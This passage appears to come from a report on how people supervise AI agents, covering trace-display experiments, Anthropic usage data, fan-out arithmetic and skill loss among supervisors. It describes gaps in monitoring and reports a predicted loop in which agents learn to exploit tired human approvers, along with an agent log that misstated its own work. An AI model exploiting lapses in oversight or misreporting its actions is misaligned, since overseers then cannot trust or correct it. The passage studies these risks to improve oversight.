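Summaries have a related weakness. An agent could honestly report "Paid 42 invoices, no problems found" based on its own interpretation of the afternoon's work, but the clerk couldn't use that summary to check whether the interpretation was right.

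Even a step-by-step log can repeat the agent's mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, describes a participant who added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

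The supervisor therefore needs records that don't depend on the agent's account of its own work. Each available record has a different gap.

| Record | What produces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or stated reasoning | The model | Anything the model misread, left out or made up |
| Log of tool calls and results | The program running the agent | Later events, such as the bank rejecting a payment overnight |
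| Payment list or account balance | The bank | Why the agent made the payment |

The supervisor can confirm from the bank's record whether the firm paid, and the tool-call log helps explain why. The agent should not be able to edit either record. Its summary is still useful for finding where to look, provided the supervisor then opens those two records.

### Three experiments with trace displays

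Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to test whether a better display of the trace helps people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, which lists the plan, each action and running summaries beside screenshots of the browser. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium pass calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many read only the final answer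 unless something in it looked odd.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph, with links from its claims to the relevant screenshots.
- The specification display left the process aside. It listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that nobody wanted to bring a guest to the museum.

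Participants judged whether each answer was right and could open the full trace if they wanted to.

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the differences could be due to task difficulty. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake more likely because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page. But people also struggled when the display didn't show the process. With the specification display, they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart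 and two for the citations.

The display in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click a requirement or assumption to see the text and screenshot behind it. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, so participants could tell information the agent hadn't found from information that contradicted the answer. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

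| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence, out of 7, across all judgments | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments were on right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. Confidence rose most, and did the most harm, among people who had just accepted a wrong answer.

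With 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also redo a task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't bother to do this at work.

The design may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the ticks and highlights by hand but based them on the agent's own reasoning, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. A supervisor's screen that took its ticks from the bank or the order system might do better, though the researchers didn't test one. At the firm, "supplier confirmed by phone" should turn green only when the clerk has recorded a call.

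Participants praised the assumptions list most. An agent makes many small choices that aren't worth an interruption, such as deciding which of two suppliers with similar names sent an invoice. Unlike a list of actions, the assumptions list would let a supervisor check the choices that matter. Participants in the first study also wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, change it and have the agent continue from there, which would take much less work than rerunning the whole task.

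### How Claude Code users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers what people do over months of ordinary use, whereas laboratory participants supervise an agent for an hour. The company analysed sessions in Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls sampled from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. To protect users' privacy, it had Claude classify the data and did not read the underlying sessions.

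Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which is a move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. It advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action and suggests they focus on whether people are in a position to monitor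 and intervene.

The study raises other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how people supervise them. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so new users started with approval prompts whether or not they wanted them. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which is unusually easy to test and compare before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people's supervision might change more slowly or in a different way.

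The measurements have other limitations. Longer turns give users more time to interrupt, so if experienced users' turns last twice as long as beginners', a rate of 9% per turn means they interrupt slightly less often per hour than beginners do. The approval figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. Anthropic also reported the approval and interruption trends separately, so users may do much of their interrupting in sessions where they still approve actions by hand.

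In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already got enough help. These figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed. With a 9% interruption rate, users could have stopped most of the harmful turns, or very few of them, like the paid testers who approved 86% of planted commands. The figures also don't show that experienced users understand agents better.

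The median turn length does favour Anthropic's reading. It was about 45 seconds, and someone who interrupts a turn that short must already have been watching. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen for that long. According to jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, more than 80% of long-running turns had little supervision. Both findings could be true if people watch short turns and leave long ones alone. Supervision would then be lightest where the agent takes the most steps.

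Claude also stops to ask for clarification, more often than users interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These questions show the supervisor which decisions need attention, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

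In the API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approvals. A person seemed to be in the loop in some way for 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which fits the finding that people stop approving individual steps as tasks get longer.

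Being "in the loop in some way" requires much less than approving the action. When researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a user's message because the agent is moderating it, with nobody steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work later, outside the data that Anthropic can see.

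The 0.8% is also a share of individual tool calls rather than whole tasks. It means that one call in every 125 was irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. If those calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 500 calls on a task would take four irreversible actions. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so a firm whose agents send emails and make payments should expect a higher share of irreversible actions.

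### How many agents one person can supervise

While one agent works, its supervisor can attend to others. The number of agents one person can supervise at once without leaving them idle or unattended is called fan-out. If each agent can run untended for a certain time and then needs a certain amount of attention:

**fan-out = time an agent can run untended ÷ time needed to attend to it + 1**

Suppose an agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. While it runs, the supervisor can give five minutes each to four other agents, so one supervisor can handle 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. Robotics researchers developed this formula in the early 2000s for people who controlled several robots.

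Claude Code's median turn lasts 45 seconds, so a user who takes a minute to check the result has a fan-out of 1.75, which in practice means one agent. An agent that runs for 45 minutes and takes five minutes to check gives a fan-out of ten. But longer runs usually produce more to check, and if checking takes 15 minutes instead, fan-out drops to four. Longer runs increase fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than running time.

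The formula also assumes that agents need attention at regular intervals, but three may need it at once and then none for ten minutes. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which running times and attention times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and five minutes, and the supervisor handles requests in the order they arrive.

| Agents | Average wait for attention | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Agents working at any moment, on average |
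|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 min | 55% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.2 min | 80% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 16.3 min | 97% | 3.9 |

With five agents, the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time, yet an agent that needs attention still waits about six minutes. If a manager responds to that idle time by adding three more agents, the average wait more than doubles and the firm gains less than one extra agent's worth of work.

Switching between agents takes time as well. A supervisor who returns to an agent after 20 minutes has to remember what it was doing and what they were worried about. If that takes two minutes, each visit lasts seven minutes and fan-out falls to 3.9. A supervisor who still tries to run five agents will keep each waiting for about 12 minutes on average. Giving one person agents that do similar work should reduce the switching time, as should a screen that shows what has changed since the last visit.

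So far, waiting has only meant lost work, because the agent has stopped. If the agent keeps running and is doing something harmful, the time its alert spends in the queue adds to the time to notice. With five agents and five minutes per alert, an alert can arrive behind four others and wait 20 minutes. If a bank allowed only 15 minutes to recall a payment, the supervisor could safely supervise only three agents, even though the formula allows five.

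Handling the most urgent alert first would help only if the supervisor could tell which one it was. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared agents to children, one needing a juice box opened and another bleeding from a cut finger, both asking with the same level of concern. A firm can rank alerts itself instead of relying on the agent's tone, for example by the amount of money involved and the minutes left to recall it.

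Supervisors who skim can also make their fan-out look better than it is. Cutting each visit from five minutes to one raises the calculated fan-out from 5 to 21 and reduces the time agents spend waiting, but the supervisor may no longer be checking anything. The attention time in the formula should be the time a proper check takes.

### Attention as the limit at Anthropic

In Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The figure excludes agents that run fully on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese business news account of the study.

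The six-to-one ratio means at least some agents must run at the same time, because an employee who works 40 hours would have 240 agent hours and a week has only 168. The ratio differs from fan-out because agents can also work while their supervisors sleep. If agents ran only during working hours, each employee would have six going at once. By the formula, giving each agent five minutes of attention would then require it to run unattended for 25 minutes.

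According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The company concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck.

That 80% is hard to interpret as a measure of delay. If it includes nights, an agent could be busy for more than half of the working day and still spend 80% of its time waiting. Suppose an agent works for 4.8 hours of a nine-hour day, finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning. It waits for 19.2 of the 24 hours, or 80%, but its supervisor is off duty for 15 of those 19.2 hours. A session that an employee has finished with but never closed would also add to the waiting time. A better measure would count only the time when the agent needs an answer, someone is on duty to give it and the answer would be useful for the work.

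Agents also pause for reasons other than waiting for a person. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night on which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one at a time. Another agent approved the plans and two models reviewed the code, so the routine didn't call for a person. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest of the time went to tool calls, such as building and testing the app, and to idle time after an agent had finished its turn. Blahunka recorded tool time and idle time separately, and a firm would need to do the same before blaming its supervisors for delays. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

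Hochstein questions whether the waiting matters, since the workforce study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. For oversight, the amount of unread work is more worrying. At 250 words a minute, an employee would need 26 hours to read a week of their agents' output in legal, policy and trust, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through about 9% of that output. Much of it is probably routine and not worth reading, but someone still has to decide which parts to read.

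Employees took on meta-work to cope with this volume, such as writing specifications for groups of agents and having one agent review another's work. Some even built an agent to sort the requests from their other agents, which shortens the queue but can also keep a serious problem from reaching a person. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and Hochstein reports that its share was highest in infrastructure teams, at 29%. These are percentages of sessions rather than hours, so they don't show how much of the week employees spend on meta-work.

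Most firms will have fewer agents per person than Anthropic and less skill at managing them. Even there, supervision competes with other work. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and it is hard to supervise six agents well during a meeting.

No one person can read everything, so large companies also need monitoring that covers all their agents at once. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish a measure of how well they can oversee and intervene in their agents' actions, and included a snapshot from Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. They would work inside the company to verify safety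 practices, report incidents and monitor these measures.

Such a measure is useful only if it separates actions that software records from actions that someone could still stop. A company could truthfully report that it monitors 99% of its agents' actions even if nobody reads the alerts until the next morning. Staffing matters as much as coverage. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a week and an automated monitor flags one in a thousand for a person to check. At five minutes each, the 10,000 flags would take 833 hours, a full working week for 21 people. With ten people, the company would have to leave more than half of the flags unread, spend less than two and a half minutes on each, or raise the threshold for flagging an action.

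## What supervisors learn about agents and what skills they lose

Suppose the clerk at the building-supplies firm has supervised the invoice agent for a year. The clerk has read hundreds of payment lists and stopped a few bad payments, and may know the agent's habits well. The clerk has also hardly ever matched an invoice to an order by hand in that time, and may have become worse at recognising forged invoices. Both changes affect how well the clerk can supervise, but we can't infer much about one from evidence about the other.

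### Three kinds of knowledge

Knowledge of the agent covers how it behaves and where it fails, for example that it mistakes payment reminders for new invoices. Knowledge of its output covers what it has produced, such as which suppliers it paid this week and why. Skill in the work is the ability to do the job without the agent.

People can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A newly hired accountant may be excellent at checking invoices but know nothing about the agent. A developer may know exactly how a coding agent tends to fail but be unable to explain the code it wrote yesterday. Each kind of knowledge therefore needs its own test. To find out whether supervising an agent increases that knowledge, researchers would also need a comparison group, because people can improve for other reasons.

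| Knowledge | A way to test it | What would show that supervising increases it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the agent | Predict which of 20 new tasks it will fail, and how | People assigned at random to supervise it improve more than people who only receive its results | Surveys and usage records |
| Of its output | Explain the work and change it with the agent switched off | Supervisors do better than people who accept the same work unchecked | A randomised study that compared using an agent with writing code |
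| Skill in the work | Do new cases unaided | Supervisors improve over months, compared with people who neither supervise nor do the work | A trial with a chat assistant, and studies of doctors |

Nobody appears to have published a study that makes any of the comparisons in the third column.

### What people learn about an agent by using it

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, notes that a mental model can include both expectations about what a system will do and a deeper understanding of its behaviour. For example, a clerk may expect the agent to pay on time. If the clerk also understands that the agent treats any email with an invoice attached as a new bill, they can predict the double payment.

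The first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) formed their ideas about agents from how tasks turned out, because the interfaces gave them few clues in advance. Some misunderstood when and why they had to take over from the agent. Others thought they had to hand over a task one step at a time, and the agent then treated the first step as the whole task.

Trial and error can correct a misunderstanding like that because the user soon sees that the task isn't finished. It works badly for failures that nobody notices. If the clerk never finds out that a payment was a duplicate, the clerk will count it as another success.

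People can therefore come to trust an agent more without knowing more about it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition rated a chatbot as increasingly competent and useful over repeated sessions. They may have learned to use it better or just become used to it. The ratings don't show which, because the study didn't test whether participants could predict the chatbot's mistakes.

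Usage records have a similar limitation. In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and four after it also adjusted for country, model and type of use. This is consistent with people learning by doing, but early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before six months. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and the success rate doesn't measure whether users notice bad answers.

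Dissanayake and colleagues found no detectable association between participants' experience with agentic tools and whether they resolved the defects in an agent's code. Participants who rated themselves as more proficient in Python did supervise more effectively. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience with agents. Still, on this evidence, a firm choosing a supervisor would do better to ask how well candidates know the work than how long they have used agents.

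### Learning by correcting and building agents

People who correct an agent have a better chance of learning how it works than people who only watch it. To correct it, they need an idea of why it went wrong, and the next attempt tests that idea. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers doing this with coding agents. When they find a mistake during review, they either fix it by hand or write a new instruction and watch the agent try again. One developer also learned about their own instructions this way, saying of such mistakes, "Most of the time, it's because I didn't communicate something."

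Sheridan's account of supervisory control includes a stage called "Learn", in which the supervisor's understanding improves with experience. *The Work Behind Delegation* replaces it with "Update Assets", because developers write down what they have learned in files that guide the agent. A lesson in a file can help every colleague who uses the agent, and it remains when its author leaves. But a supervisor who inherits a file of fifty good rules may not know which failure each one prevents, or notice when an update to the agent makes one useless.

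*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had enabled them to do. About 12% of the answers described new kinds of work, mainly building for agents and directing them. Developers said they had learned new skills with AI and had put into words the unwritten standards they wanted it to follow. Writing down a standard can expose gaps in one's own understanding. Anthropic's copywriters, for example, had to work out what "sounds right" meant before they could write an evaluation. However, the learning in the survey was self-reported, and no one tested what the developers knew.

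A firm could run a small experiment to test whether building an agent teaches people about it. Half of a team would build and correct the agent while the other half only watched the finished version, and then everyone would predict how it would handle twenty difficult invoices. If the builders predicted more of its mistakes, that would be good evidence that they had learned from building it.

### Expertise and success in 400,000 coding sessions

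Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) is the largest study of the expertise people bring to this work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating doesn't depend on job title, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

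For verified success, the strictest outcome, Claude had to judge that the user had achieved their aim, and the transcript had to contain firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice-rated sessions | Sessions rated intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

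Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so gaining a working knowledge of the subject appears to help much more than going from there to mastery. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation, so the gain is less likely to come from experts choosing easier tasks.

Knowing how to program made only a modest difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they mostly needed to understand the problem.

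The link with expertise is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert and also generates the evidence that verified success requires. A session that goes badly may also make its user look like a novice, because Claude corrects them more. Partial success doesn't require firm evidence, so it avoids the first problem, and the gap is still large. Novice-rated sessions fell short of even partial success 23% of the time, compared with 8–9% for the rest.

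None of this shows that supervising agents makes people experts. Anthropic rated expertise and success in the same session and did not follow anyone's expertise over time. The accountant who catches the agent's mistake at the end of the month may have learned how from ten years of closing the books by hand. The results could look the same even if supervising agents taught people nothing or slowly weakened their expertise, as long as people with more expertise at the time did better.

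To show that supervising agents creates expertise, researchers would have to assign some people new to a subject to supervise agents and others to do the work themselves, then test both groups months later. If the supervisors learned as much, a firm could train new staff by having them supervise agents from the first day. Until someone runs that experiment, a firm that needs expert supervisors should assume they have to learn the work some other way.

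### Understanding what the agent produced

The most direct evidence on how well people know an agent's output comes from *(Im)Paired Programming* by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools for building a small web game, a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Some students used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

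The students didn't know they would be tested. Afterwards, they answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. Half of the questions tested recall, such as which functions their code contained. The other half asked what a piece of code was for, or what would happen to the website if that code changed. They then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help.

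Students with the agent finished the original game faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but understood their code less well. The difference in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. When they had to extend the game, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group despite starting from better code, and they did worse once the researchers controlled for the quality of that code.

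The students could read each of the agent's edits and its summary of what it had done, but many had little reason to. "I didn't have to think at all," one wrote. Six students at some point let edits through by sending the next prompt, and they averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. Seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, which was still below the average of the students who wrote their own code. These seven had also scored higher on a quiz before the task, so careful review may not explain the whole difference between the two groups who used the agent.

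Questions about predicting what a change will do were the only type on which agent users were not clearly worse. For real oversight, that ability is more useful than remembering function names, which a supervisor can look up. The study was also limited to students working on a small game in a single session with GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Developers who have to maintain a system for years have more reason than these students to study how it works. Even so, 12 of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) worried about losing their understanding of the code they worked on.

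People can also mistake knowing what an agent was supposed to produce for knowing what it did produce. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which sets out ways to measure developers' understanding, points out that someone can explain in general terms how a feature ought to work without describing the code they actually have. If asked how the agent checks bank details, the clerk could describe the firm's policy accurately but be wrong about how the agent handled yesterday's payments.

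### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a skill when AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

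Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is probably the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most.

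Shen and Tamkin think developers learned from the errors they ran into. The typical developer without AI had to resolve three errors, while the typical AI user ran into only one. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by style.

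| Style | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
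| Had AI find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These figures imply an average of about 69% for the 12 people in the first three rows, roughly the same as for developers without AI, and about 33% for the other 12. So it may be possible to use AI without learning less. However, the developers chose their own styles, and those who asked good questions may already have been quicker learners. The groups are also tiny, so one or two people could have changed any row's figure.

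The trial is good evidence about learning a new tool with a chat assistant over about an hour, but weaker evidence about supervising agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents need even less participation from the user. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since an agent makes it easier to behave like the four people who had AI write everything. The trial also measured whether people gained a skill, not whether they lost one, so it is most relevant to a new clerk who has never processed invoices without the agent.

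*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so two people can submit equally good work even if one used AI to supplement their practice and the other used it instead of practising. Yao linked these users to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that people who used AI to supplement their practice are more likely to qualify for these contests. Employers therefore can't tell from a record of good AI-assisted work whether someone could check that work alone.

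### Losing a skill one already has

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Some described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding.

They were especially concerned about losing what people learn by accident. An engineer who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learns how the system fits together along the way. Claude can go directly to the fault, so the engineer may miss that learning. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose, and said it took experience to see the problem. One senior engineer felt fairly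 safe, having learned the job "the hard way", but thought that someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

Others disagreed. One said they learned faster because they could test ideas more quickly. Another admitted to losing skills but said that they "could come back if they ever needed to". These are the opinions of people whose employer makes Claude and could see who had answered. Nobody tested their skills, so the study explains how supervision could suffer but doesn't show whether it has.

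The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks possible growths. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found an adenoma when working without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

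Doctors who get used to AI pointing out growths may search less actively when it is off. But the study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

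A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
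|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more growths when they used AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so using AI did not clearly teach them lasting skills.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. Their trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% for the experienced doctors.

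If the effect exists, an agent's supervisor is in a similar position to the Polish doctors, because the agent keeps working and the supervisor has to step in occasionally. But a doctor using AI still performs the whole examination and makes the decisions. An agent takes over the work itself, so its supervisor gets far less practice. The supervisor could therefore lose more skill, but neither study measured this.

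### Bainbridge's irony and the out-of-the-loop problem

The concern that supervisors lose skills is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to industrial operators when machines take over their routine work. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But operators used to stay in practice by doing the routine work. As the automation improves, they practise less often and have to take over in more unusual cases, so they are least prepared for the hardest part of their job.

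Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. The senior engineer at Anthropic who learned "the hard way" belongs to the first generation. If the next generation lacks that experience, a firm's supervision may work well for several years and then get worse as people retire, even though the agent has not changed.

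A supervisor can lose track of a task in minutes, faster than they lose skills. This makes it harder for them to take over, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a shift from taking part to passively receiving information, which reduces situation awareness. After an hour of barely looking at the screen, even a clerk with twenty years' experience can be slow to deal with a failing agent because they don't know what the agent has already done.

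In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser that then failed. People had more trouble taking over after full automation than after keeping some part in the decisions. This may be a reason to leave the supervisor some real decisions even when the agent could make them all.

A supervisor may handle a failure badly because they have lost the skill or because they have lost track of the task. To check whether skill was the cause, the firm can give them a similar case with all the facts and plenty of time. If they solve it easily, they had probably lost track of the task.

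### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on agents have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise the task. This weakens their judgment, so when they approve work they rely more on fluent explanations and on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

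Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could also affect the agent. Developers often train and evaluate systems using people's approvals. If tired or inattentive supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are harder to scrutinise. Supervisors then become even less careful. In machine learning terms, the human becomes a part of the reward system that the agent can exploit. Mitchell and colleagues predict this loop but don't demonstrate it in any deployed agent.

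Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These points explain why adapting is harder, but not why people would fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that an explanation can be wrong or make a person too trusting. This fits the experiment in which a clearer trace display raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

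The paper contains no new experiment, and much of the evidence it cites concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. That evidence supports the narrower claim that handing over work can weaken the skills of the person who used to do it, but it doesn't show that supervising causes the loss. Someone who hands work to an agent and never looks at the result loses the same practice and learns nothing about the agent. A supervisor probably keeps more skill than that person, but less than someone who still does the work by hand. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore plausible only when supervisors are compared with people who still do the work themselves.

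The second comparison applies to most firms, because their supervisors used to do the work. If a clerk was good at catching forged invoices when the firm introduced the agent, the firm can't assume the clerk will be as good two years later.

### Active direction and skills that nobody needs

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that directing an agent is much more active than watching a control panel. Claude Code users make most of the planning decisions, and experienced users often interrupt the agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, half said agents had cut their workload but also found five or more supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

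The results on learning partly support this reply. Shen and Tamkin's developers did well on the quiz if they asked questions and worked through the answers. In the web-game study, students who translated the requirements into technical instructions understood their code better than those who pasted the requirements in. But effort alone doesn't guarantee learning. The four developers who repeatedly had AI fix their errors took the longest and learned the least, perhaps because they never had to find the causes themselves. Actively directing an agent also exercises only some skills. A user who makes 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions gets much more practice at choosing what to build than at noticing faults in how the agent built it.

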